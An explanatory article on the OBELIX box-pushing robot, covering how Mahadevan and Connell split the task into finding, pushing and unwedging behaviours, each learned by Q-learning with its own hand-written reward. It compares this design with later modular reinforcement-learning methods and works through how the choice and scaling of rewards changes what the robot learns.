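# Separate reward functions for each behaviour in the OBELIX box-pushing robot

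## The robot, the task and learning from reward

OBELIX was a small mobile robot that learned to push boxes by trial and error. Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell ran the experiments around 1990 at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result of each one. They split the job into three behaviours (finding a box, pushing it, and getting free when stuck) and wrote a separate reward by hand for each, rather than the usual single reward for the whole job. In their tests, the robot pushed boxes for longer when the job was split this way than when it had to learn the job as a whole.

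A few years later, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) surveyed the field in *Reinforcement Learning* and found that most of the interesting learning robots relied to some extent on splitting the task into parts and giving each part a useful reward. OBELIX is a good case for studying this approach because each reward takes only a line or two to write down, and a reader can work out on paper what a robot might do to collect it. Splitting also adds work that is easy to overlook, because somebody has to choose the parts, decide when each one applies and write a reward for it. Even then, a robot may find a way to earn the reward for a part without doing that part of the job.

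Two observations motivated the project. First, some roboticists were building controllers out of many small behaviours, such as following a wall, and a person had to program each one laboriously, with a deep understanding of how that particular robot and its surroundings interact. Second, writing a reward for a task is often much easier than writing a program that does the task. A designer can give a robot a point for every step in which it keeps a carton moving, without knowing how far the robot should turn when the carton starts to slip off to the left. Mahadevan and Connell reasoned that if the robot could learn the turning for itself, the designer would no longer need that deep understanding.

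### OBELIX and its surroundings

The robot had a round, three-wheeled base 12 inches across. It sent its sensor readings by radio to a workstation, which chose one of five actions at each step and sent back motion commands. The robot could move forward or turn in place, to the left or right, by either 22 or 45 degrees. It could not back up, so when it was pressed against a wall it could only turn until the floor ahead was clear.

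OBELIX's main sensors were eight sonar units, four pointing forward and two to each side. Each covered about 20 degrees, so together they covered at most 160 of the 360 degrees around the robot. Hayes (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, explains that because of the gaps, a small object could vanish from one sonar before the next one detected it when the robot turned slightly.

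Each sonar could measure distances up to about 35 feet, to the nearest quarter of an inch, but Mahadevan and Connell reduced each reading to two bits. The NEAR bit came on for an object between 9 and 18 inches away, and the FAR bit for one between 18 and 30 inches. A forward-facing infrared detector with a response distance of 4 inches turned on the BUMP bit when something was right against the front of the robot. The STUCK bit came on when the motor drew more than a fixed amount of current while driving forward, as it does when the wheels strain against something that will not move.

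Eight sonars with two bits each make 16 bits, and BUMP and STUCK bring the total to 18, which gives 2^18 = 262,144 possible readings. With five actions available for each reading, there were 1,310,720 combinations of reading and action. A learning run lasted 2,000 steps, so it could try at most about 0.15% of them. The true number of readings was probably smaller. If a sonar registers only one distance at a time, its two bits cannot both be on, and the count drops to 3^8 × 4 = 26,244, which is still far more than a robot could encounter in 2,000 steps.

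The boxes were empty rectangular paper cartons of about a cubic foot, roughly as wide as the robot, and the room was a cluttered laboratory with walls and other fixed obstacles. For the experiments, a "box" was anything the robot could push and could tell apart from a wall. Mahadevan and Connell presented the task as a simplified version of what a warehouse robot does, while conceding that "clearly one would not use a round robot to push square boxes". The mismatch makes the task harder because a carton rotates unless the push goes through its centre of drag. A round robot touches a flat face at a single point, so a small error in aim is enough to start the carton turning. Kaelbling and colleagues describe box-pushing as a well-known hard problem in robotics because the result of any one action is very uncertain. The cartons were also difficult to detect with sonar.

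### Reward, state, action and policy

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation in which the learner chooses among its possible actions. For OBELIX, the state was the current pattern of 18 bits. The reward is a single number the learner receives after an action, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The learner has to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. After each action it observes only the reward and the next state, not which action would have been best, so it has to try other actions to find out about them.

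"Over the long run" needs a definition, because a robot with no fixed stopping time could collect reward forever. The common solution is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

### The Q-learning rule

To find good policies, Mahadevan and Connell used Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in a 1989 doctoral thesis. The method keeps a number Q(x, a) for each state x and action a. This number is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state x and then chooses as well as it can from there on. Once the estimates are good, the policy follows directly: in any state, take the action with the highest Q. After every step the program corrects one estimate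 with this rule:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β (r + γE(y) − Q(x, a))

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The robot took action a in state x, received reward r and ended up in state y. E(y) is the estimated worth of y, which is the largest of the five values Q(y, b), one for each action b available in y. The expression in parentheses is the error in the old estimate, the difference between r + γE(y), the action's worth as estimated from the latest step, and Q(x, a), the previous estimate. The learning rate β (beta), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct at once. A small β limits the effect of a single unusual result but slows learning.

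Hayes, whose lecture draws on the longer 1992 journal article, gives a learning rate of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for pushing a carton and 0 for everything else, and all its estimates start at 0. It repeatedly turns towards a carton, drives up to it and pushes it. On the first pass, only the push brings a reward, and its estimate rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second pass, driving up to the carton leads to a state now worth 0.5, so the estimate for driving up rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the third pass, the estimate for turning rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.1.

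### Credit assignment and perceptual aliasing

The turn in that example was a good move, but it brought no immediate reward. Working out that it deserves some of the credit for the later push is the problem of temporal credit assignment. Q-learning solves this by passing value backwards one step at a time, which is slow when the reward is far away. A robot that starts across the room from a carton might need twenty correct moves before its first push, and under the rule above the first move would get no credit until the twentieth repeat of the sequence. A real robot in a laboratory will hardly ever repeat a sequence exactly. This is the main reason to expect separate rewards to help. If the robot also gets a reward for reaching the carton, the moves across the room can get credit from that reward before any credit reaches them from the push.

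Credit also has to spread between similar states, which is the problem of structural credit assignment. OBELIX will never see most of its 262,144 possible sensor readings, so what it learns about a box straight ahead should carry over to a reading that differs only in one side-sonar bit.

Another problem is perceptual aliasing, which occurs when two situations need different actions but look the same to the sensors. BUMP came on at 4 inches and NEAR began at 9, so if both distances count from the front of the robot, a carton 6 inches ahead would not turn on any forward bit, and the reading would match that of an empty floor. Hayes points out that something similar happens in ordinary pushing, where the carton often bounces away from the bump sensor and BUMP turns off in the middle of a push. The robot should then go after its carton, whereas on an empty floor it should look for one somewhere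 else. A policy that depends only on the current 18 bits has to choose the same action in both situations.

More practice does not solve this problem. Kaelbling and colleagues note that Q-learning works well with small amounts of aliasing but is no longer guaranteed to settle on the right values, and that in some simple environments its estimates swing back and forth. Splitting the task offered a partial solution for OBELIX, because the test that switches a behaviour on can take recent events into account, such as a bump. The same reading can then lead to one action while the robot is pushing and another while it is searching.

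### The subsumption architecture

The split came from the subsumption architecture, a way of building robot controllers that Rodney Brooks developed at MIT. Most mobile robots of the time used a chain of stages that turned sensor data into a model of the world, made a plan from the model and carried out the plan. Such a robot could not run until every stage existed. Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, instead divided the controller by the robot's outward behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. The builder debugs each layer thoroughly before adding the next, and does not change it afterwards. A higher layer takes control by suppressing a lower layer's signals and substituting its own. The lower layer keeps running, and its commands take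 effect again as soon as the higher layer stops interfering.

Connell had written a thesis on robots of this type, and OBELIX's three behaviours follow its style. Getting free ranks above pushing, which ranks above finding. Mahadevan and Connell wrote this ranking and the tests for when each behaviour applies. A programmer had written what each of Brooks's layers did, but OBELIX learned which action to take within each behaviour.

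### Earlier learning robots and the four publications

OBELIX was not the first robot to learn from reward. Leslie Kaelbling, then at the California company Teleos Research, was also trying to shift the work of programming from people to the machine. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, reported that this work had led to new learning algorithms and a demonstration on a small mobile robot. The robot task in Kaelbling's 1990 thesis was to move towards a bright light. The state had only 4 bits, which gives 16 possible readings, compared with a quarter of a million for OBELIX.

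Shewchuk and Viola (1989), in *Implementing a Learning System for Subsumption Architectures*, had already built a wandering robot with learning modules embedded in a subsumption architecture, and they too argued that the architecture makes learning easier. Their robot used a utility function to learn the actions that bring about a predetermined desirable state. Mahadevan and Connell's AAAI-91 paper does not cite this work, and their claim that earlier work on learning from reward had been limited to tasks learned as a single behaviour seems a little too sweeping given that robot. The separate reward for each behaviour in OBELIX and the direct comparison with a robot that learned the same task as a single behaviour appear to be new.

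The work came out in four versions. *Automatic Programming of Behavior-Based Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 1990 as IBM research report RC 16359. Mahadevan and Connell then published a five-page paper, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), in the proceedings of a machine learning workshop at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois. The paper starts from two practical problems: rewards come too rarely, and it is hard to find a good way to encode what happened earlier.

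In the same year they presented a six-page paper, with the same title as the IBM report, at AAAI-91, the American national conference on artificial intelligence. The robot's dimensions and sensor ranges given above come from that paper. It includes a learning curve only for finding boxes, and Mahadevan and Connell referred readers to the IBM report for the curves on pushing and getting free. The longest published version is the 1992 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 55, pages 311 to 365), which includes data from a simulator as well as from the robot. They also reworded their main conclusion, from saying in the AAAI-91 abstract that the split controller was better for learning the task to claiming in the 1992 abstract that it speeds up learning by turning one complex task into a set of simpler ones.

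## Three behaviours and the rule that chose between them

Mahadevan and Connell decided before OBELIX started running what the three behaviours were, when each could take control, and which took priority when several could. They divided each behaviour into a test for whether it is appropriate at the moment (its applicability condition) and a rule for choosing an action when it is. The robot learned only the rule for choosing actions. Hayes describes this as giving the robot a "plan sketch" for box-pushing and letting it fill in the details.

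### When each behaviour applies

The finder looks for something that might be a box and drives the robot up to it. It is always applicable, so it needs no test, but it ranks lowest and controls the robot only when neither of the other two behaviours applies.

The pusher keeps a carton moving across the room until the carton jams against something immovable, such as a wall. In the AAAI-91 paper, the pusher applies whenever the robot is actively pushing a box. Hayes gives a more literal version in pseudocode, where the test succeeds if BUMP is on or was on recently. The two versions differ slightly because a wall also turns on BUMP. Under the literal version, a robot that drove up to a wall would come under the pusher's control until its wheels began to strain.

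The unwedger applies whenever the STUCK bit signals that the robot has stalled, and it is meant to turn the robot far enough to drive forward again. Mahadevan and Connell found that this behaviour was surprisingly hard for the robot to learn. OBELIX easily learned to turn when it stalled, but it did not readily learn which way to turn or how far.

These tests nearly determine the ranking. The finder always applies, so any behaviour ranked below it would never run. It must therefore come last, which leaves only the order of the other two. A robot that has just jammed a carton against a wall will usually have BUMP and STUCK on together. If the pusher ranked higher, it would stay in control, and the unwedger, whose job is to break contact with the carton, couldn't run until that contact had already been lost.

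### One control step

Each step of a learning run goes as follows:

1. The workstation reads the 18 sensor bits.
2. It tests whether the pusher and the unwedger apply.
3. Of the behaviours that apply, it picks the one with the highest rank.
4. It looks up that behaviour's Q values for the current reading and sends the robot the action with the highest value. One time in ten, it sends a random action instead, so that the robot keeps trying alternatives.
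5. The robot carries out the action. The workstation reads the sensors again and computes a reward, using the reward function of the behaviour that chose the action.
6. It uses this reward to correct the same behaviour's Q values, and leaves those of the other two alone.

Hayes describes the program as three copies of Q-learning, one for each behaviour. The ranking therefore determines which copy learns as well as which one acts. A run of 2,000 steps provides 2,000 learning updates, shared among the three behaviours, and the unwedger receives none while the robot is moving freely.

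### An episode from start to finish

The episode below is invented, but it follows the rules in the AAAI-91 paper. The robot finds a carton, loses it, recovers it and jams it against a wall. "Timer" marks a behaviour that still counts as applicable after its condition has lapsed, and the next part explains why.

| Step | Situation | BUMP | STUCK | Applicable | In control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
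| 1 | A carton is two feet ahead | off | off | finder | finder | forward |
| 2 | The carton is a foot ahead | off | off | finder | finder | forward |
| 3 | The robot touches the carton | on | off | pusher, finder | pusher | forward |
| 4 | The carton moves but starts to rotate | on | off | pusher, finder | pusher | forward |
| 5 | The carton has slipped off to the left | off | off | pusher (timer), finder | pusher | left 22° |
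| 6 | The carton is a few inches ahead | off | off | pusher (timer), finder | pusher | forward |
| 7 | The robot touches the carton again | on | off | pusher, finder | pusher | forward |
| 8 | The carton hits the wall and the wheels strain | on | on | all three | unwedger | right 45° |
| 9 | The wall is still in the way | off | off | unwedger (timer), pusher (timer), finder | unwedger | right 45° |
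| 10–13 | The robot drives off along the wall | off | off | unwedger (timer), pusher (timer), finder | unwedger | forward |
| 14 | Both timers have run out | off | off | finder | finder | forward |

At step 4 the pusher's highest estimate was for going forward, and going forward lost the carton. The penalty for losing contact lowers the pusher's estimate for going forward in that reading, so after many such mistakes it should come to choose a turn instead. The finder brought the robot up to the carton, perhaps at a bad angle, but its estimates do not change because this scheme does not adjust them for how well the push goes afterwards.

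### The five-step timer

Steps 5 and 6 would have gone differently if the pusher had applied only while BUMP was on, because the finder would have taken over as soon as the carton slipped away. The finder might well have driven the robot back to the carton. But the pusher would never have been in control without contact, so it could not have learned that turning left after a slip works. To avoid this, Mahadevan and Connell kept the pusher applicable for five steps after the robot loses contact. If the robot touches the carton again within those five steps, as at step 7, the count restarts the next time contact breaks.

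They also kept the unwedger in control for five steps after a stall ends. The AAAI-91 paper gives no separate reason for this, but the way the sensor works may explain it. STUCK depends on the current that the motor draws while driving forward, so the bit may well be off while the robot turns in place, even if a wall is still in front of it. Without the timer, the unwedger could lose control after a single turn, before the robot had tried driving forward to test whether the turn was big enough.

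A lingering unwedger also keeps the pusher from taking control, because it still ranks higher. This is useful just after a jam, when the carton is still against the wall and a pusher in control at step 9 might drive the robot straight back into it. At other times it is a drawback. Suppose the robot runs into a second carton at step 11. BUMP comes on and the pusher's condition holds, but the unwedger keeps control through step 13. If the robot is still touching the carton at step 14, the pusher takes over then. If the robot touched it only at step 11, the pusher's timer covers steps 12 to 16, but the unwedger controls the first two, so the pusher has three steps to recover the carton instead of five.

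Setting the timer to five was a practical choice, and the AAAI-91 paper does not report trying other values. A much shorter timer would leave the pusher too little time to recover a carton, while a much longer one would keep it in control long after the carton had gone, delaying the finder's search for another.

### A short memory

The split helps with perceptual aliasing because the timer gives the robot a small amount of memory. When every bit is off, the robot may be facing an empty floor or a carton six inches ahead. If it touched a carton within the last five steps, the program looks up the action in the pusher's Q values, which can come to favour driving forward. Otherwise it uses the finder's Q values, which can come to favour turning to search.

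In their workshop paper of the same year, Mahadevan and Connell presented this as an easy way to encode what happened earlier. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a more general remedy in their survey, which is to base each decision on a window of recent observations. For OBELIX, a window of two readings would have 36 bits, or about 69 billion combinations. Three behaviours with separate Q values keep the total much smaller, at most three times the original 262,144 readings, or under 800,000.

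The memory is also very crude, because it records that the robot touched something recently but not which way the carton went. If the carton slips into one of the gaps between the sonars, the pusher gets the same blank reading whether the carton is on the left or the right, so it must take the same action in both cases. The reading also omits the number of steps left on the timer, so the pusher cannot learn to act differently on its last step than on its first.

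### Learning when to switch

Pattie Maes and Rodney Brooks had already programmed the individual behaviours of a six-legged robot by hand and had it learn when each should be active, as described in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (1990). Kaelbling and colleagues class both that project and OBELIX as gated behaviours, in which a set of behaviours proposes actions and a gating function selects which one goes to the motors. Mahadevan and Connell fixed the gating function and had OBELIX learn the behaviours, the reverse of Maes and Brooks's approach.

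Mahadevan and Connell argued that theirs was the harder learning problem. Their rewards could take several values, while Maes and Brooks used a binary signal. Maes and Brooks also had feedback at every step, so they did not need to pass credit back from a late reward to an early action. This describes the rewards fairly, but it does not establish whether the behaviours or the gate are harder to get right by hand. The gate was easy to write for three behaviours whose tests nearly determine their order. It would be harder to write for a robot with a dozen behaviours that can all reasonably apply at once.

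Mahadevan and Connell named learning the behaviours together with the rule for choosing between them as future work. Long-Ji Lin took a step towards this in 1993, in work that Humphrys (1995) summarises in *W-learning*. In Lin's system, each behaviour learns its own part of the task, and another learner works out which behaviour to use in each state. Humphrys points out that this other learner needs a reward for the whole task, and if that reward comes only at the end, somebody has to invent interim rewards. Splitting the task was meant to avoid much the same difficulty in training a single learner to do the whole job.

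### Why the three rewards did not have to be comparable

Because the ranking of the behaviours is fixed, their rewards don't need to share a common scale. The program compares Q values only within a behaviour, to choose among its five actions. In the AAAI-91 paper the finder can earn 3 for a good step and the pusher only 1, but this does not make finding three times as important as pushing.

It is easy to check how far this goes. Suppose a designer multiplies all of the pusher's rewards by a positive number k, and that all Q values start at 0. The Q-learning rule then gives

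kQ + β(kr + γkE − kQ) = k[Q + β(r + γE − Q)]

so every Q value for the pusher is exactly k times what it would have been. The action that had the highest value still has it, and the robot would behave identically at every step. There is one qualification. One of OBELIX's two learning methods groups similar readings together, and it uses a fixed threshold for how far apart their Q values may be. With that method, the designer would have to multiply the threshold by k as well.

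The ratio of the numbers inside a single reward function does matter. Raising the pusher's penalty for losing a box without changing its reward for pushing could change what it learns. But the designer can set both numbers by thinking only about pushing.

### Behaviours that bid for control

Later systems often dropped the fixed ranking and let the learned values decide which behaviour controls the robot. Humphrys did this with W-learning, after observing that in Brooks's scheme the programmer still has to choose which behaviour wins. In each state x, every behaviour proposes an action with a weight W(x), and the robot carries out the proposal with the largest weight. In one of Humphrys's illustrations, a foraging robot has a food behaviour and a hiding behaviour. The hiding behaviour's weight is always 9. The food behaviour's weight is 10 when the robot has no food and 5 when it is carrying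 some. So the robot goes out, picks up food and brings it back to its nest, although neither behaviour has any information about the other.

The robot learns the weights from experience. When a behaviour loses the contest for a state, the program adjusts its weight with the rule

W(x) ← (1 − α)W(x) + α(P − A)

where α is a learning rate. P is the long-run reward that the behaviour predicted for its own proposal, and A is its estimate after the robot did something else: the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state that followed. The weight therefore settles near the average loss that the behaviour suffers from not getting its way. The program leaves the winner's weight alone. A winner loses nothing, so updating its weight would drag it towards zero until another behaviour overtook it, and control would change hands forever. Humphrys's program also updates the Q values of all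 the behaviours after every action, each with its own reward, whereas OBELIX used each step to teach only one.

Some invented numbers for step 5 of the episode, when the carton has slipped off to the left, show how the scale of the rewards can change the robot's action. In this example, the finder's Q values are 3.0 for going forward and 1.0 for turning left, and the pusher's are 0.2 and 0.9. Under OBELIX's ranking the pusher is in control, so the robot turns left. Under W-learning, the finder loses 2.0 if the robot turns left and the pusher loses 0.7 if it goes forward, so the finder's weight ends up higher and the robot goes forward. Multiplying the pusher's rewards by ten doesn't change what counts as good or bad pushing, but it raises the pusher's loss to 7.0. The pusher's weight then overtakes the finder's, and the robot turns left.

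Humphrys regarded this as an advantage. A designer may well want a strong predator-avoider, with a reward of −10 for seeing a predator, or a weak one, with −0.1, and can choose between them simply by changing the size of the reward. But the sizes have to be right, so Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate solutions, to search for sets of reward functions that made a simulated robot good at gathering food while avoiding predators.

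Another approach is to add the values. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each module outputs its Q values for all the possible actions, and an arbitrator chooses the action with the highest total. This allows compromises, since an action that is second-best for every module can be chosen. Adding is just as sensitive to scale. With the numbers above, going forward totals 3.2 and turning left 1.9, but multiplying the pusher's rewards by ten changes the totals to 5.0 and 10.0.

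Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They simulated a rabbit on a five-by-five grid with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The food module earned 1 for eating and lost 0.1 for each step without eating. The wolf module lost 1 for meeting the wolf and gained 0.1 for each step without meeting it. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the rabbit that used summed values settled at a clearly lower score. Scores did not drop this way with their method, in which an arbitrator learns which module to put in charge.

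This arbitrator needs its own reward, and Simpkins and Isbell used the same formula they used to score the rabbit: 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. That favours their method in a direct comparison with summed values, because the summed-value method never had access to the score. It does not affect the finding that summed values did worse after the change of scale, because there they compared the summed-value method with itself.

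Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, had argued that no way of combining the modules' preferences will remove the problem entirely. They treated the modules as voters and applied Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems. As Simpkins and Isbell set out the argument, a good rule should meet five conditions. It should work for any set of modules and choose any action that all the modules prefer. Its choice between two actions should not depend on whether a third is available. Multiplying one module's values by a constant should make no difference, and no module should always decide the action. If there are three or more actions, no rule can meet all five conditions.

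OBELIX had five actions, so the theorem applies to it, and its ranking of behaviours does not satisfy the last condition. At any one step, the highest-ranked applicable behaviour decides alone, however strongly the values of the others favour a different action. The applicability conditions keep this tolerable by changing which behaviour decides, but the robot cannot compromise between behaviours. If two actions were almost equally good for the pusher and one of them was far better for the finder, the program could not take that difference into account.

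Ranking the behaviours causes few problems in box-pushing, because the three jobs mostly come one after another. A robot that is already pushing a box doesn't need to look for one, and a robot that has stalled cannot push. The rabbit's two jobs, eating and avoiding the wolf, overlap all the time. If avoiding the wolf took priority whenever a wolf was in sight, and the wolf never left, the rabbit could starve even with food nearby.

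## The three reward functions and how they were chosen

Because the behaviours had a fixed ranking, Mahadevan and Connell could write each reward without considering the other behaviours. Each of the three rewards gives a positive number for one event, a negative number for another, and 0 on every other step. The table lists the amounts from the AAAI-91 paper alongside what the designers wanted and what the sensors could detect.

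| Behaviour | Reward | Penalty | What the designers wanted | What the sensors check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | +3 for going forward and turning on the central front NEAR bits | −1 if those bits are off | Find boxes and tell them from walls | Is anything 9 to 18 inches ahead? |
| Pusher | +1 for going forward while still bumped | −3 for losing contact with the box | Keep the box centred and moving until it jams | Is anything within about 4 inches of the front? |
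| Unwedger | +1 when no longer stalled and able to go forward | −3 if still stalled | Turn far enough to drive away | Does the motor strain when driving forward? |

The paper states a default reward of 0 only for the finder. The same default is the natural assumption for the other two, since the paper mentions no other amounts for them.

The robot receives these rewards often. The finder, for example, is rewarded or penalised on every step it takes across an empty floor. Booth, Knox and colleagues note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches the real goal is often sparse and hard to learn from, so designers tend to replace it with a denser one. The denser reward has to depend on something the robot can check at almost every step, which for OBELIX meant a few sensor bits.

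### The finder

Mahadevan and Connell rewarded the finder for bringing something into the NEAR range of the central forward sonars, to encourage the robot to go towards objects. One NEAR bit among those sonars was enough to earn the reward. They called the test a "matched filter" for boxes, an engineering term for a detector designed to pick up a signal of a particular shape.

In practice, the test responds to any object at the right distance, so the finder earns a reward of 3 for a wall as well as for a carton. The full 18-bit reading may well contain enough information to tell them apart, since a wall will probably turn on more of the sonars, but because the reward is the same, the finder is not trained to do so. OBELIX discovers that an object will not move only when it drives into it and stalls. By then another behaviour is in control, so the finder learns nothing from the result.

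The finder also gets no reward for making contact with a carton, because there is a gap between the ranges of NEAR and BUMP. It loses 1 when a forward step takes the robot from 10 inches away to 6, and another 1 on the step that makes contact.

On an empty floor, the finder receives a reward of −1 at every step. With Hayes's γ of 0.9, a finder that never found anything would have a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Reaching an object sooner therefore gives a higher total, even though the finder gets no reward for covering ground.

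### Did the bits have to switch on?

Later writers interpret the phrase "turned these bits on" in two ways. In Hayes's pseudocode, the finder earns 3 for any forward move that ends with the front NEAR sonar on, even if it was already on. John Koza and James Rice, who used genetic programming on a similar box-pushing task in 1992, describe a reward that the robot earns only when the bits switch from off to on.

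The two versions can give very different total rewards. Suppose the robot starts 20 inches from a carton and moves forward 3 inches at a time, to 17, 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2 inches. Under Hayes's version the rewards are 3, 3, 3, −1, −1 and −1, a total of 6. Under Koza and Rice's version they are 3, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1, a total of 0.

Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, explains that, in general, a learner rewarded for being in a place will stay there, while one rewarded only for arriving will step away and come back. OBELIX's finder falls somewhere between these cases even under Hayes's version, because the robot earns the reward of 3 only by moving forward, not by standing still.

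The evidence is mixed on whether the reward required the bits to switch on or only to be on. The AAAI-91 paper also describes rewarding the robot "whenever the NEAR sensor bits on the front sonars turn on", which in ordinary English means a change from off to on. But the penalty in the same passage depends on the bits being off, not on their switching off, which suggests that the program used only the reading after each move. Hayes's function is consistent with this, since it takes the old state as an input but never uses it, and a test for switching would need it.

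Hayes also cites the 1992 journal article and gives settings that the AAAI-91 paper leaves out, so the pseudocode may follow the article. It may instead follow a version that John Hoar built at Edinburgh for another robot, Asterix. The finder's final average of 0.16 per step with one of the learning methods is possible under both versions of the reward function, so it doesn't show which one was used. Even if only switches counted, a robot that kept turning the bits on with a forward move and off with a turn would average 1 per step. Hayes's version is more explicit, so it is slightly more likely, but the question remains open.

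### The pusher

The pusher's job is to keep a carton centred in front of the robot by turning whenever the carton rotates to one side. It gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it goes forward and stays bumped, and −3 when it loses contact. The reward doesn't measure centring, so a well-judged turn is valuable only because it makes later pushes possible and prevents loss of contact.

"Contact" here means that the infrared detector senses something within about 4 inches. This tolerance lets the robot turn slightly without a penalty. Suppose OBELIX is touching the middle of a flat carton face, with the detector at the robot's front edge and the robot's centre 6 inches from the face. After a 22-degree turn, a line straight ahead from the centre meets the face at 6/cos 22°, or about 6.5 inches. That is about half an inch beyond the robot's edge, so BUMP stays on.

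After a 45-degree turn, the same line is about 8.5 inches long, so the face is 2.5 inches from the detector and still within range. But the line now meets the face 6 inches to one side of its middle, at the very edge of a foot-wide carton. The pusher could therefore lose 3 points for "losing contact" after a hard turn while the robot is still touching the carton.

The wording of the AAAI-91 paper leaves two details uncertain. One is whether the pusher earns a reward of 1 for a push that ends in a stall. The comparison system, which learned the whole task with one reward, earned nothing for such a step, but the description of the pusher has no explicit condition about stalling. The difference affects at most one step per jam, because the unwedger then takes over.

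It is also unclear whether the pusher loses 3 once for each slip or on every step without contact, though "whenever it loses contact" fits a single penalty better. If a carton slips away for good, the pusher stays in control for five more steps. It would lose 3 in total under a single penalty but 18 under a repeated one, because it would lose 3 on the step that lost the carton and 3 on each of the next five. A repeated penalty would therefore give the pusher a much stronger incentive to recover the carton quickly.

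### The unwedger

The unwedger loses 3 if the robot is still stalled after a step, and earns 1 once the robot is free and able to go forward. If STUCK turns off while the robot is turning in place, even with a wall still ahead, the robot can find out whether it has turned far enough only by trying to drive forward. The unwedger then loses points mainly for trying too early.

This reward gives little guidance about which way to turn. A robot facing a wall needs two 45-degree turns to drive along it, and a robot in a corner may need three or more. Turning left and turning right have the same immediate result until one of them clears the way, and a left turn followed by a right turn of the same size leaves the robot where it started. This may partly explain why OBELIX had trouble learning which way and how far to turn. The paper doesn't specify whether a freed robot earns 1 only once or on every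 forward step until the five-step timer runs out.

### What the ratios imply

The finder gets a reward of 3 for a success and −1 for a failure, while the pusher and the unwedger get 1 and −3. If p is the fraction of successes among steps with a nonzero reward, the finder's average over those steps is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is zero when p is 25%. For the pusher and the unwedger, the average is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is zero when p is 75%. The finder's final average of 0.16 would correspond to a success rate of 29% if none of its steps had a reward of 0.

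A learner compares actions with one another, so these break-even percentages matter only when one of the alternatives earns 0. Suppose a carton has started to rotate and pushing again has a 60% chance of keeping contact. The expected immediate reward for pushing is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A small turn that keeps contact earns 0, so turning is better on this step. If the penalty for losing the carton were only 1, the expected reward for pushing would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and pushing would be better. Later rewards also count and could change either result, but a larger penalty generally favours correcting the robot's aim before pushing on.

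Humphrys proved that the amounts would not matter at all if a reward function had only two values and the behaviour stayed in control forever. Call the values r and s, with r the larger. With γ at 0.9, the discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. If the steps that earn r have a total weight of c, the steps that earn s have the remaining 10 − c, and the discounted reward is

cr + (10 − c)s = 10s + c(r − s)

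Since r − s is positive, the policy with the largest c is best whatever the two numbers are. So if every pusher step earned either 1 or −3, changing the −3 to −1 or −100 would not change the best policy. With a third reward value, the best policy can depend on the numbers chosen. The pusher can lower its risk of losing the carton by spending more steps on turns that earn 0, and the size of the penalty determines how many of these turns are worthwhile.

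### Multiplying the rewards or adding to them

Multiplying all of one behaviour's rewards by a positive number does not change its best policy. This follows from the Q-learning rule described earlier. Humphrys compares this scaling to changing the unit of measurement.

Adding a constant c to every reward is less safe, because it can change the order of the policies. OBELIX's behaviours give up control, and one that hands over after n steps gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) in total. When γ is 0.9, that is 1.9c for two steps and 6.5c for ten. A positive constant therefore favours policies that keep the behaviour in control for longer, and a negative one favours policies that end its turn sooner. If a behaviour never gave up control, every policy would gain the same c/(1 − γ), or 10c, and their order would stay the same.

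Suppose the pusher is in control and the robot is ten good pushes from a wall, where the carton will jam and the unwedger will take over. If the program looks up the jammed state in the pusher's own table of Q values, it gets the starting value of 0, because the pusher never acts when STUCK is on. The ten pushes are worth 6.5 in discounted reward. Pushing is therefore better than turning back and forth by 22 degrees against the carton, which keeps BUMP on and earns 0 forever.

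If the designer adds 3 to every reward to get rid of the negative numbers, a good push earns 4, a neutral turn earns 3 and losing the carton earns 0. Pushing to the wall is then worth 4 × 6.5, or about 26, while turning back and forth against the carton forever is worth 3 × 10 = 30. This seemingly harmless change has made endless turning better than pushing the carton to the wall.

This follows from a general result that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. A designer can add a bonus of γΦ(y) − Φ(x) for each move from state x to state y without changing which policies are best. Φ, called a potential, assigns a number to each state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that adding a constant c is a special case, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state, or −10c when γ is 0.9.

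*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the result needs an extra condition when a task can end, and that the usual choice is to set the potential to zero in the final state. For the pusher, a potential of zero in the jammed state would make the bonus on the last push 10c instead of c, or 30 when c is 3. The ten pushes would then be worth about 36.5, again 6.5 more than turning forever. A plain constant leaves out this larger final bonus, so it can change the best policy.

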